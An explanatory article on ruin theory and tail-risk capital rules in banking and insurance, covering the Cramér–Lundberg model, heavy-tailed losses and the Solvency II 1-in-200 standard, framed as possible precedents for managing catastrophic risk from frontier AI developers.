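# Ruin theory and tail-risk management in insurance and banking as precedents for AI

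## What is insolvency, and why do insurers and banks hold capital against it?

Ruin theory is the branch of actuarial mathematics that studies how likely an insurer is to run out of money, given its premiums, claims and starting capital. Tail-risk management is the broader practice, among insurers, banks and their supervisors, of preparing for rare, very large losses. Both are used to avoid insolvency. A firm is insolvent when it owes more than it owns or cannot pay its debts when they are due. Some lawyers, economists and AI researchers now propose applying the same tools to companies that build advanced AI.

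### A small balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a firm owns on one side and where the money for it came from on the other. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, explains that assets equal liabilities plus capital. Suppose a small bank has £100 million of loans and other assets. It funded £92 million of them by borrowing from depositors and bondholders, and these debts are its liabilities. The other £8 million came from shareholders or from past profits that the bank kept, and is its capital. When loans go bad, the bank still owes £92 million, so the whole loss comes out of its capital.

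| £ million | At the start | After a loss of 5 | After a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Liabilities | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Capital | 8 | 3 | −2 |

A bank with assets of £100 million and liabilities of £92 million has £8 million of capital. A loss of £5 million falls only on the shareholders. A loss of £10 million leaves the bank £2 million short, so it could not repay all its creditors even if it sold everything at full value. An insurer's balance sheet works the same way, except that its main liability is an estimate of the claims it expects to pay on policies it has already sold. An insurer with the same starting figures can therefore become insolvent without losing any assets, if a hurricane raises its liabilities from £92 million to £102 million.

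The usual phrase, that banks "hold" capital, is a bit misleading. Farag and colleagues point out that capital is a source of funding, and the bank has already lent it out. A bank with £8 million of capital doesn't keep £8 million in a vault. This confusion affects policy. The Stanford economist Admati (2024) complained in a letter to US regulators that a senator had described capital as money "on the sidelines" that banks could otherwise lend.

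A bank should cover the losses it expects through the interest it charges, and hold capital for losses beyond those. Farag and colleagues imagine a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing. If it charges the other 95 a little over 5% interest, it breaks even. If twelve borrowers default in a year, the bank needs capital to absorb the extra losses.

### How an insurer earns money from other people's losses

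Insurance starts from pooling. The actuarial course notes *Pooling and Insurance* give the example of a person with a 1% chance of losing $10,000. The expected loss is $100, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically fall from the average, is about $995. If *n* such people agree to split their losses evenly, each still expects to pay $100. If the losses are also independent, meaning that one person's loss doesn't change the chance of another's, the standard deviation of each share falls to $995/√*n*. That is about $100 with a hundred members and about $10 with ten thousand.

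Members of a pure pool still don't know how much they will have to pay. An insurance company charges them a fixed premium instead, and its shareholders put up capital to cover the bad years. The premium is the expected $100 plus a loading for expenses and the shareholders' return. With enough customers, the company can be fairly sure of earning that loading, and it needs little capital relative to its business. *Economic basis of insurance*, a manual from the British tax authority HMRC, gives the example of an insurer covering 100,000 cars, each with a one-in-ten chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that thefts exceed the expected 10,000 by more than 2% is a little under 2% (the manual puts it at about 1%). An insurer with only ten cars has a one-in-four chance of paying at least double what it expected.

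All of this depends on independence. Let ρ be the correlation between any two losses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. If a single loss has variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), the average of *n* losses has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

Only the second term shrinks as the pool grows. Even with ρ at 0.1, the standard deviation in the $10,000 example stays above about $315 per member, however large the pool gets. The Imperial College lecture notes *Insurance Mathematics* identify independence as the main weakness of the standard assumptions, because it is reasonable in normal conditions but wrong in a major hurricane, when thousands of policyholders claim in the same week.

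### Why people can run on a bank

Most policyholders can claim only after something has gone wrong, but a depositor can ask for the money back at any time, even though the bank has lent it out as a 25-year mortgage. Because banks routinely use short-term borrowing to fund long-term loans, they can fail even if none of their loans go bad.

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a small example of the model he and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. A hundred depositors put in $1 each. The bank invests the money in an asset that returns $2 per dollar after two years, but only $1 if the bank cashes it in after one. It promises depositors $1.28 if they withdraw after one year, or $1.813 if they wait until the second. If 25 of them need their money early, the bank cashes in $32 of assets to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which is enough to pay the other 75 the $1.813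 each that they were promised.

Now suppose depositors start to expect a run. If 79 of them withdraw early, the bank owes them $101.12 but has only $100, so those who waited get nothing. Even a depositor who expects only 57 of the hundred to withdraw early does better to join them, because waiting would then pay less than $1.28. The fear of a run is therefore enough to cause one, even if nobody has made a mistake.

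Farag and colleagues call a bank cash-flow insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, whatever its assets are eventually worth. In practice, either kind of insolvency can lead to the other. Depositors leave when they doubt a bank's capital, and a bank that sells assets in a hurry to pay them takes losses that reduce its capital. Admati explains the US bank runs of spring 2023 this way. She argues that depositors fled Silicon Valley Bank because they rightly suspected that it was already insolvent. Accounting rules had let the bank ignore the fall in market value of bonds it planned to hold to maturity, but only until it had to sell some. Admati has campaigned for higher capital requirements since 2010, and this explanation suits her campaign. Still, depositors have much less reason to run from a bank with plenty of capital.

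### Why owners left alone choose too little capital

Shareholders mostly don't want to supply much capital, mainly because of limited liability, the legal rule that they can lose no more than they invested. The "names" who backed policies at Lloyd's of London once lacked this protection and were liable for losses with everything they owned, but that arrangement changed after a scandal in the 1990s.

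Suppose the bank with £8 million of capital is offered a gamble with even odds of gaining £20 million or losing £24 million. The gamble loses £2 million on average. But shareholders would keep the whole gain and could lose only their £8 million, so they would gain £6 million on average. Creditors would bear the remaining £16 million of the loss and get none of the gain, so they would lose £8 million on average. If shareholders had £24 million at stake, they would bear the whole loss themselves and would refuse the gamble.

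Creditors who saw this coming would charge more interest or decline to lend, but guarantees remove their reason to do so. Deposit insurance, under which the state or an industry fund repays depositors if the bank fails, is a good way to prevent the run Diamond describes. But as Chicago Booth notes in an article on the same model, it can also encourage a bank to take excessive risk, since risky investments will no longer scare depositors away. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. An expected government bailout has the same effect, even if nobody has promised one.

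*The Leverage Ratchet Effect* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2018) showed that once a firm is in debt, its shareholders will resist reducing that debt even when doing so would make the firm as a whole more valuable. The shareholders would pay for the reduction, but much of the benefit would go to the remaining creditors, whose claims would become safer. Admati adds that no healthy company outside banking chooses to borrow anywhere near as much as banks do.

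Bankers reply that shareholders' money is expensive and that higher requirements raise the cost of loans. Admati thinks this confuses a private cost with a social one. The Bank of England accepts that higher requirements impose some cost on the economy and tries to weigh it against the damage from crises. Its Financial Policy Committee reaffirmed a system-wide capital benchmark of about 13% of risk-adjusted assets in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026). The earlier benchmark was 14%. Some respondents objected that 13% is towards the low end of academic estimates of the best level. The two sides disagree about how much capital to require, but neither proposes leaving the choice to shareholders.

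A related problem arises when the people who bear the loss never lent the firm anything. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied parties who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral firm with assets *y* smaller than *L* will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, because it can lose only *y*. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 faces a possible liability of $100,000. A $5,000 precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by ten percentage points would prevent $10,000 of expected harm but reduce that person's expected liability by only $3,000, so they skip it.

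Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The plant's neighbours have no contract with the company, so they can't demand payment for bearing the risk, as a bank's bondholders can by asking for more interest.

Shavell found two difficulties with insurance, the obvious remedy. First, a person with $30,000 who buys full cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on damages that the victims would otherwise have borne, so he may reasonably decide not to buy it. Second, if such people do buy cover, they take more care only if the insurer can observe their care and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise they may take less. The basic problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays whenever it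 causes harm.

### Tails, and states with no exit

The amount of capital an insurer or bank needs depends on how likely losses of each size are. A probability distribution describes this completely, and its tail covers the largest losses. In a thin tail, probability falls quickly as losses get larger, while in a heavy tail it falls so slowly that a single event can make up most of the total loss.

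Very large insurance claims are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a thin-tailed one with the same average. If claims average £1 million and follow an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, about one in 22,000 exceeds £10 million and one in 485 million exceeds £20 million. If they have the same average but follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5, about one in 164 exceeds £10 million and one in 465 exceeds £20 million. The Pareto is a power law, meaning that the chance of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α, where α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail.

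When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average of past losses never settles on a stable value, however many years of data one collects. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collected published estimates of α of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and from cyber incidents, and around 0.7 for some windstorm losses. Researchers have also fitted such models to pandemic deaths and the sizes of wars. Chen and Wang defend these models against the objection that no real loss can have an infinite mean because the world has a finite amount of money. They argue that the models fit the data better, and that capping them can give results that are misleading or depend on the correction used. The estimates rest on few observations, since a common method uses only the largest 1% to 5% of a sample.

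If the estimates are roughly right, pooling can backfire. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) studies cases in which combining independent losses with infinite mean makes a bad outcome more likely at every threshold. When a heavy-tailed total is large, a single loss is usually responsible, which a Mathematical Association of America book review describes as the principle of a single big jump. The chance that the average of *n* losses exceeds some high level is therefore roughly *n*^(1−α) times the chance that one loss alone exceeds it. For a hundred losses, pooling makes the bad outcome a hundred times less likely if α = 2, but five times as likely if α = 0.65. An insurer can protect itself by capping what each policy pays, but losses above the cap then fall on the policyholder, or on the victims if the policyholder cannot pay.

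Firms and regulators summarise tail risk with two numbers. Value-at-risk is the loss that a firm has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period, such as 99% over one year. Expected shortfall is the average loss across a given percentage of worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of years.

Neither number shows that a firm can recover from an ordinary bad year but not from ruin. *M8 Ruin Models* (Chen, 2026) defines ruin as the moment when an insurer's surplus, the insurance term for capital, falls below zero. This can happen even to an insurer whose premiums exceed its expected claims, if the large claims come early. Ruin theory treats ruin as an absorbing state, meaning that a process that enters it never leaves. Suppose the bank in the table loses £10 million this year and would have made £15 million next year. The two years together would have produced a £5 million profit,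 but the bank closes before the second year begins. If the good year had come first, the bank would have survived with £13 million of capital. Small risks also accumulate, so a firm with a 1% chance of ruin every year has a 63% chance of ruin within a century.

The word "never" is too strong for real firms, since courts restructure companies and governments rescue them. The failure of one firm is also usually tolerable, because creditors recover part of their money and other firms take over the customers. Farag and colleagues say that British supervisors aim to keep failures from disrupting critical services, rather than to run a "zero-failure" regime.

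Several of these problems may apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether these developers are judgment-proof or rely on government rescue, among other distortions. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurers could do a lot to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, but only if governments intervene to shape the market. However, capital and insurance pay for losses after they happen, and some of the harms that people fear from AI, up to the ruin of a civilisation, could not be compensated or reversed. Which insurance and banking practices could still help to manage catastrophic risk from AI?

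## How do actuaries calculate the probability of ruin?

Filip Lundberg, a Swedish actuary, informally introduced the standard model of an insurer's ruin in his doctoral thesis of 1903, and the mathematician Harald Cramér made it rigorous in the 1930s. The model shows how much capital an insurer needs for a given level of safety, and how strongly that amount depends on the tail of the claims distribution.

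### The Cramér–Lundberg model

An insurer starts with surplus *u* and collects premiums at a steady rate *c*. Claims arrive at random, λ of them a year on average, and the chance of a claim tomorrow doesn't depend on how many came last week. (This is a Poisson process.) The claim sizes *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are independent draws from a single distribution with mean μ. If *N*(*t*) claims have arrived by time *t*, the surplus is

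*C*(*t*) = *u* + *ct* − (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*_*N*(*t*)).

The ruin probability ψ(*u*) is the chance that *C*(*t*) falls below zero at any time in the future, however distant.

Expected claims are λμ a year. If *c* is no larger than this, ruin is certain whatever the starting surplus. This holds even when premiums exactly match expected claims, because a random path with no upward trend eventually falls below any level. The requirement that *c* exceed λμ is called the net profit condition. Actuaries usually write *c* = (1 + ρ)λμ, where ρ is the loading, so ρ = 0.2 means that premiums are 20% above expected claims.

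A loading doesn't rule out ruin, because large claims may come early. An insurer with no starting capital is ruined with probability 1/(1 + ρ), which is 83% at a 20% loading. Only the average of the claim distribution affects this probability, but the distribution's shape matters a great deal once the insurer has capital.

### Lundberg's inequality

Lundberg's main result concerns how fast ψ(*u*) falls as *u* rises. It uses the adjustment coefficient *R*, the positive number that solves

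λ(E[e^(*RY*)] − 1) = *cR*,

where E[ ] means the average over possible claim sizes. To see where this comes from, consider the quantity e^(−*R* × surplus) as an index of danger. It is close to 0 when the surplus is large, 1 when the surplus is zero, and above 1 when the surplus is negative. Premiums push the index down at a proportional rate of *cR*, and claims push it up at an average proportional rate of λ(E[e^(*RY*)] − 1). With *R* chosen to solve the equation, the two effects cancel and the index has no tendency to rise or fall. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The wealth of a gambler who plays only fair games is another example.

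Lemvig (2023), in *Stochastic Processes in Non-Life Insurance*, gives the proof that follows from this. The index starts at e^(−*Ru*). A gambler can't change the average result of a fair game by choosing when to leave, so the average is still e^(−*Ru*) if the calculation stops at ruin or at some distant date, whichever comes first. On every path that has ended in ruin, the index is above 1. On all the others it is at least positive. The average must therefore be at least as large as the probability of ruin by that date, and this remains true as the date moves further away. Hence

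ψ(*u*) ≤ e^(−*Ru*).

Every extra 1/*R* of capital divides this bound by about 2.7. The bound is a good guide to the true value, since for large *u* the ruin probability is close to a constant times e^(−*Ru*). An insurer that has an *R* can therefore reduce its risk of ruin cheaply, because a fixed amount of extra capital makes ruin ten times less likely.

### Two insurers with the same average claim

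Two hypothetical insurers each charge a 20% loading and face claims that average 1 unit of money. One has exponential claims, which are thin-tailed. The other has Pareto claims with tail index 2, so the chance of a claim larger than *x* is (1 + *x*)^(−2).

For exponential claims with mean 1, the equation gives *R* = ρ/(1 + ρ) = 1/6. There is also an exact formula, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Risk theory* traces to work by Lundberg and Cramér:

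ψ(*u*) = (1/1.2) × e^(−*u*/6).

Setting this equal to 0.5% gives *u* of about 31. The insurer needs capital worth 31 average claims.

For the Pareto claims, no *R* exists. The term e^(*RY*) grows exponentially with the size of the claim, while the chance of so large a claim falls only as a power. The average of e^(*RY*) is therefore infinite for every positive *R*, and no premium can balance it. The usual substitute comes from Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982), in *Estimates for the probability of ruin*. For large *u*,

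ψ(*u*) ≈ (1/ρ) × (1/μ) × ∫ P(*Y* > *x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *u* to infinity.

Here the integral is 1/(1 + *u*), so ψ(*u*) is about 5/(1 + *u*). A ruin probability of 0.5% therefore requires *u* of about 1,000.

| Target ruin probability | Capital needed, exponential claims | Capital needed, Pareto claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 31 | about 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 45 | about 10,000 |
| 0.005% | 58 | about 100,000 |

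Both formulas come from the same argument about new lows. The surplus may at some point fall below its starting level. If it does, the process in effect restarts from there and may later reach another new low. At a 20% loading, the chance of each further low is 5/6, so there are five lows on average over the insurer's whole future. Ruin happens if the drops from one low to the next add up to more than *u*.

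With exponential claims, the drops are also exponential with mean 1, so it takes many of them to use up the capital. An insurer that fails after starting with capital of 31 will typically have set about 27 new lows by then. With Pareto claims, a single drop exceeds *u* with probability 1/(1 + *u*). By the principle of a single big jump, the sum of five drops exceeds *u* about five times as often, which gives 5/(1 + *u*).

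Managers should get more warning of ruin with exponential claims than with Pareto claims. Suppose each insurer expects 100 claims a year. If the insurer with exponential claims fails, it typically does so over about 15 months, during which claims are 20% more frequent and 20% larger than expected. The insurer with Pareto claims may look healthy until the day of the claim that ruins it, and Lemvig calls this kind of ruin "highly unpredictable". Policyholders or a guarantee scheme would have to bear the deficit at ruin, which averages 1 with exponential claims. With Pareto claims, there is an even chance that it exceeds the entire original capital of 1,000.

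Heavy tails also cause problems for pricing. *Risk theory and premium principles*, a university lecture, describes rules that set the premium at the expected claim plus a multiple of its variance or standard deviation. These Pareto claims have infinite variance, so the rules would give an infinite premium.

The approximation 5/(1 + *u*) is very inaccurate for small *u*. At *u* = 0 it gives 5, when the correct probability is 0.83, but at *u* = 1,000 it is only about 6% too low. Asmussen and Binswanger used simulation to study its accuracy and suggested an alternative in *Simulation of Ruin Probabilities for Subexponential Claims*.

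Simulation is often the only way to calculate the probability of ruin, since exact formulas exist for just a few claim distributions. The obvious method is to simulate many possible futures and count how many end in ruin. Lemvig points out that a path that avoids ruin never ends, and that ruin is so rare that the error can be larger than the estimate. When the true probability is 0.5%, it takes about 20,000 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the estimate. If *R* exists, actuaries can instead simulate a distorted version of the process in which ruin is certain, then reweight the results to correct for the distortion.

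### How realistic are the assumptions?

Lemvig lists several objections to the model. Real policyholders differ from one another and change insurers. Claims are seasonal, and some, such as those for flooding, may become more frequent over time. The model also lets surplus grow without limit, though real shareholders would want some of it as dividends. Dividends matter because if an insurer pays out everything above a fixed ceiling and never raises new money, a bad enough run of claims is certain to ruin it eventually.

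Investment risk can have the same effect. *A proof of a conjecture in the Cramér-Lundberg model with investments* (2010) considers an insurer that puts its surplus into a risky asset with average growth rate *a* and volatility σ. If 2*a*/σ² is 1 or less, ruin is certain at any starting capital. An asset with 8% growth and 40% volatility gives a ratio of exactly 1. Most insurers hold much safer portfolios, but the result shows that a calculation based on claims alone can miss the main danger.

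Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic, because a real insurer can raise capital, buy reinsurance or change its prices after a bad year. Rolski (2010), in *Some Problems in the Theory of Risk*, treats ruin as a technical event. Here *u* is the amount a company is willing to risk in one branch of its business, and "ruin" means that the company has to take some drastic action there. Researchers have also studied Parisian ruin, which happens only if the surplus stays below zero for a set length of time. Rolski concedes that some results in ruin theory seem to have "limited scope in practical situations".

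Independence is harder to defend, as the hurricane example showed. Biard, Lefèvre and Loisel (2008) studied heavy-tailed claims that are normally independent but can suddenly become strongly dependent. They call this a correlation crisis and use the sub-prime mortgage crisis as their example. They extended some of the standard approximations to this case, but an insurer using them still has to estimate how dependent the claims would become, which it can hardly learn from normal years.

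### When nobody knows the claim distribution

All the figures so far assume that the insurer knows λ, μ and the shape of the tail. In practice it estimates them from past claims, and errors in those estimates can do more damage than a heavy tail.

*Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks* (Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel, 2011) studies an insurer whose claims are exponential with an unknown mean. All the claims share the same mean, for which the insurer has only a probability distribution. One of the paper's examples is directly comparable with the Pareto insurer above. If 1/mean follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1, any single claim again exceeds *x* with probability (1 + *x*)^(−2). The average claim is still 1, and no one could tell the two insurers apart by looking at one claim.

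At a 20% loading, however, the ruin probability in this example never falls below about 20%, no matter how much capital the insurer has, because there is a 20% chance that the true average claim is above 1.2. In that case premiums don't cover claims, the net profit condition fails, and ruin is certain, though more capital delays it.

Dutang, Lefèvre and Loisel (2013), in *On an asymptotic rule A+B/u for ultimate ruin probabilities*, found the same pattern in a wide class of models. The ruin probability is roughly *A* + *B*/*u*, where *A* is the chance that the business is underpriced and *u* is the insurer's capital. More capital reduces the second term but does not change *A*. If the insurer can rule out, with some margin, every value of the mean that would make the business unprofitable, *A* is zero and the ruin probability again falls exponentially as capital grows.

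The 20% floor assumes that the insurer never corrects its premiums, but a real insurer would notice it was losing money and raise them. The outlook is also much better when conditions change from time to time. *A ruin model with a resampled environment* (Constantinescu, Delsing and colleagues, 2019) lets the claim rate, claim sizes and premium rate switch at random moments among a fixed set of possibilities, and still obtains a bound like Lundberg's for light-tailed claims. In practice, the insurer has to learn that its prices are wrong before its capital runs out. It usually can when claims are moderate and frequent, but when they are rare and enormous, the first clear evidence may be the loss that ruins it.

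Actuaries can also calculate the highest probability of ruin among all models reasonably close to their best guess. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) did this in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* for an insurer with a 10% loading over a period in which it expects 100 claims. They started from a common approximation that uses only the mean and variance of claims, and drew the actual claims from a Pareto distribution with tail index 2.2. With capital of 200, the approximation underestimated the probability of ruin by a factor of about 19 million.

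Blanchet and Murthy then calculated the highest ruin probability among all models within a certain distance of the approximation. They estimated that distance from a sample of claims. This highest probability equals the ruin probability that the original approximation gives for a smaller amount of capital. For an insurer with capital of 200, it is the probability that the approximation gives for 69. To keep the chance of ruin below 1%, the insurer needs capital of about 200, rather than the 60 that the approximation alone gives.

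This method tends to overestimate the probability of ruin. In the same test, its estimates were about 11 times too high, still a far smaller error than the approximation's. Insurers already make similar adjustments. Blanchet and Murthy note that insurers often multiply the premium or capital for a poorly understood risk by three or four, which actuaries call the "hysteria factor". The method's weak point is that the distance may be too small if the sample happens to contain no extreme claims.

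### From all time to one year

Lundberg's ψ(*u*) is the probability of ruin at any future time, but modern solvency rules mostly cover only the next year. *Non-Life Insurance Mathematics* (Geiss and Geiss, 2018) introduces ruin theory through the European Union's Solvency II rules. Since 2016, these rules have required an insurer's assets to cover its liabilities over the next twelve months with a probability of at least 99.5%. In the terms of the previous section, this is a value-at-risk test.

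The shorter horizon has practical advantages. Insurers draw up their accounts every year, and most non-life policies last about that long, so a company can reprice its business before the next test. This deals with much of the problem of permanent underpricing. A supervisor can also step in after a bad year, while some capital is left. Actuaries also don't have to assume that shareholders will leave the profits in the company forever. That assumption matters in the Pareto example, where an insurer that expects 100 claims a year and starts with capital of 1,000 has a 0.5% chance of ruin, about half of which lies more than 50 years ahead.

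For the same two insurers, a one-year test at 0.5% requires capital of about 19 with exponential claims and roughly 130 with Pareto claims, compared with 31 and 1,000 over all time. The one-year target is weaker because a 0.5% chance of failure every year adds up to about 5% over a decade. It also shows less of the difference between the two insurers, since the heavy-tailed one needs about 7 times as much capital as the other, compared with 32 times over all time.

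The probability of ruin still depends mainly on the tail of the claim distribution. In an otherwise average year, a single claim of about 150 or more would ruin the Pareto insurer with capital of 130. With 100 claims a year, one that large comes about once in 230 years, so the company's own records probably don't contain one. For natural disasters, insurers therefore rely on catastrophe models, which simulate events that may never have happened.

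## How small a chance of insolvency is small enough?

Ruin theory can show how much capital an insurer needs for a given chance of failure, but someone has to choose that chance. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), which created Solvency II, set it at 0.5% a year for the EU. The capital an insurer needs to meet this standard is called the solvency capital requirement (SCR), and it covers the policies the insurer has already sold and those it expects to sell in the next twelve months.

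### Where the number came from

The rules that Solvency II replaced used fixed ratios. A life insurer, for example, had to hold capital equal to 4% of its reserves, the money it sets aside for future claims. The Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance's *White Paper of the Swiss Solvency Test* (2004) points out that this penalised caution, since an insurer that set aside larger reserves for similar policies also had to hold more capital. The requirements also didn't depend on how an insurer invested its assets. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives the example of two insurers with identical policies that faced the same requirement, even though one held all its assets in cash and the other held only risky investments.

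The European Commission decided to base its new capital requirement for insurers on a probability of ruin. According to its *Solvency II Impact Assessment Report* (2007), the figure of 0.5% began as a working hypothesis in July 2005. EU insurance supervisors tested it in 2006 in a study covering 24 countries. In non-life insurance, the new requirement was 2.5 to 4.5 times the old one, though much of the increase disappeared after allowing for changes in how insurers valued their assets and liabilities. Most insurers already had enough capital to meet it, but some small ones did not.

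The Commission believed that 99.5% roughly matched a BBB credit rating, which Standard & Poor's gave to insurers with "good" capital adequacy. It considered a stricter standard, equivalent to an A rating, which would have protected policyholders better but raised insurers' costs and made it harder for them to compete with foreign firms. It also considered a looser one, equivalent to BB, which would have helped insurers compete but left policyholders less safe. The Commission kept the 99.5% standard to balance policyholders' safety with insurers' competitiveness, and accepted that no set of rules could prevent every failure.

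This justification is fairly thin. The Commission marked each option 0, + or ++ against its objectives, but the comparison contains no estimate of what a failure costs or how many failures a stricter rule would prevent. The Bank of England at least tries to weigh such costs when it sets its capital benchmark for banks. The 0.5% seems to have been kept mainly because it was close to a standard that rating agencies already considered adequate and most insurers could afford.

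### Two ways to read 1 in 200

The Commission said the number could mean either that a particular insurer would fail once every 200 years or that one insurer in 200 would fail each year. The averages are the same, but the second reading can be misleading if insurers tend to fail together.

Europe has about 3,900 insurers, so a 0.5% annual chance of failure for each means about 20 failures a year on average. If the failures were independent, nearly every year would have between 11 and 28. If all the insurers owned the same shares and covered the same coastline, there might be no failures for two centuries and then thousands in a single year. Each insurer would meet the 99.5% standard in both cases. But healthy insurers could take over the policies of 20 failed competitors, while nobody could take them over if most of the industry failed at once.

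### Why banks and Swiss insurers use other numbers

*An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains why the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses a 99.9% confidence level in its credit risk formula. At that level, losses should exceed a bank's capital only once in a thousand years. The Committee conceded that this "might seem rather high". It chose this level partly because some of the capital that counts, called Tier 2, absorbs losses less well than Tier 1, which is mostly shareholders' money. It also wanted a margin for errors in banks' own estimates and in the model itself. Because the 99.9% includes these allowances, it isn't a forecast that a bank will fail once in a thousand years. The European Commission mentions another common justification for the high level, that bank failures threaten financial stability.

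The Swiss Solvency Test uses expected shortfall. In its white paper, the Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance proposed that an insurer should have enough capital to cover its average loss in, for example, the worst 1% of years and still be able to pay another company to take over its policies, including the cost of the capital that company would need. The office preferred expected shortfall because it expected insurers to suffer occasional very large losses, and value-at-risk doesn't measure how far a loss goes beyond the threshold.

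The Commission considered expected shortfall and agreed that it was excellent in theory. It chose value-at-risk because most insurers and banks already used it, and because expected shortfall would be more expensive and harder to calculate properly. An insurer with its own approved model may use a different measure if it protects policyholders equally well.

A 99% expected shortfall usually requires more capital than the EU standard, a 99.5% value-at-risk, despite its lower percentage. Boonen (2017), in *Solvency II solvency capital requirement for life insurance companies*, compared the two measures for a fictitious seller of annuities, which pay an income for life. An expected shortfall at about 98.8% required the same capital as the EU standard. The difference depends on the tail of the losses. The table shows this for a thin-tailed normal distribution and a power law with tail index 2,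 with capital under the EU standard set at 100 in each column.

| Standard | Capital, normal losses | Capital, power-law losses |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% value-at-risk (Solvency II) | 100 | 100 |
| 99% expected shortfall (Swiss Solvency Test) | 103 | 141 |
| 99.9% value-at-risk (banks' credit risk) | 120 | 224 |

If losses have thin tails, an insurer could cut its chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.1% with only 20% more capital. If they have heavy tails, it would need to more than double its capital. A regulator therefore can't sensibly choose an acceptable chance of failure without some idea of how heavy the tail is, because that determines what extra safety costs.

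### What happens below the requirement

An insurer can fall below the SCR and still be solvent. Suppose it has assets of €100 million, liabilities of €92 million and an SCR of €8 million. If it loses €3 million, its assets still exceed its liabilities by €5 million, but that is less than the SCR, so its supervisor can intervene.

The European Commission calls this arrangement a "ladder of supervisory intervention", with the SCR at the top and the minimum capital requirement at the bottom. Supervisors take stronger measures as an insurer's capital falls from the SCR towards the minimum. An insurer that breaches the minimum faces the most severe action, which can include losing its licence. The Commission wanted the minimum to be simple to calculate because a national court might have to check it before letting a supervisor act.

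EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, explains in *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021) that insurers must also watch for signs of trouble and report them immediately. In the cases it studied, supervisors and insurers most often responded with a recovery plan or a request for cash from shareholders or the parent company. The Swiss white paper lists other possible measures, including lower dividends, safer investments, a halt to new business and new managers chosen by the supervisor.

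The ladder works best when losses build up gradually. If a single huge claim ruins an insurer, as with the Pareto claims in the previous section, its supervisor has no time to use the intermediate steps.

### Can anyone measure a 1-in-200 event?

Most insurers calculate the SCR with a standard formula, which applies a series of shocks to their balance sheets. Each shock is supposed to be a 1-in-200 event. In the version Boonen used, shares listed in developed countries fall by 39%, and death rates fall permanently by 20%, which is bad for a company that sells annuities. The formula then combines the losses on the assumption that they are unlikely to happen together. If an insurer needs 60 for market losses and 30 for longer lives, and the correlation between them is 0.25, the total is

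√(60² + 30² + 2 × 0.25 × 60 × 30) ≈ 73.

This is much less than the 90 it would need if both happened at once. Boonen warns that the method can severely underestimate the total when losses are not normally distributed or when they become more closely linked in a crisis.

Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, objects that nobody can measure a 1-in-200 event. Insurers often have only about 15 years of usable records. Actuaries fit a curve to ten or so observations and read the 1-in-200 loss from its far end, but the observations show only ordinary variation, and there is no reason why the same curve should describe a catastrophe. Frezal's example is a stock market that has fallen by 50%. Panic might turn this into a fall of 80%, or the authorities might stop it by suspending trading and injecting money. These possibilities imply very different amounts of capital, and past data can't show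 which amount is right. Longer records don't solve the problem, because the world of 200 years ago had no cars, electricity or modern healthcare.

Simple arithmetic supports the objection. A 1-in-200 loss has only a 7% chance of occurring in 15 independent years. If a loss of that size is really a 1-in-50 event, it still has a 74% chance of not occurring in those years. An insurer's own records would therefore probably contain no sign that its requirement was much too low. Frezal is a little too pessimistic, since insurers can combine their data, and some records of share prices, deaths and storms are much longer. But even these contain few extreme events.

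Frezal quotes the usual defence, that the method is "better than nothing". The European Commission had given a better one in its 2007 report, arguing that a single risk measure would serve as a common benchmark for the standard formula and for insurers' own models. A common benchmark can be useful even if the probability attached to it is wrong. If every insurer measures risk in the same way, a supervisor can see which ones are weaker and whether a particular one is getting worse. The ladder needs a consistent trigger, and it doesn't matter much whether the true probability at that trigger is 1 in 100 or 1 in 400. In its 2021 review, the Commission reported that common rules had made insurers easier to compare.

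However, a yardstick works only if its errors are similar for everyone. The Commission admitted in 2007 that insurers' own models involve "considerable subjectivity" in their design and data. If two insurers both assume thin tails and only one is right, they may look equally safe when they are not. Defending 0.5% as a yardstick also means giving up its literal meaning, and not everyone does. Insurance Europe, the industry's European federation, says the capital rules ensure a yearly chance of insolvency of "no more than 1 in 200".

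### How often insurers actually fail

EIOPA has records of 219 failures and near misses in 31 European countries between 1999 and 2020. In *Unnecessary and expensive*, an article for Insurance Europe, Scorgie counts 93 actual insolvencies among them. That means roughly 0.1% of about 3,900 insurers became insolvent each year, a fifth of the rate the EU standard would allow. The true rate is probably higher, because EIOPA at first asked each country for only its five most economically significant cases.

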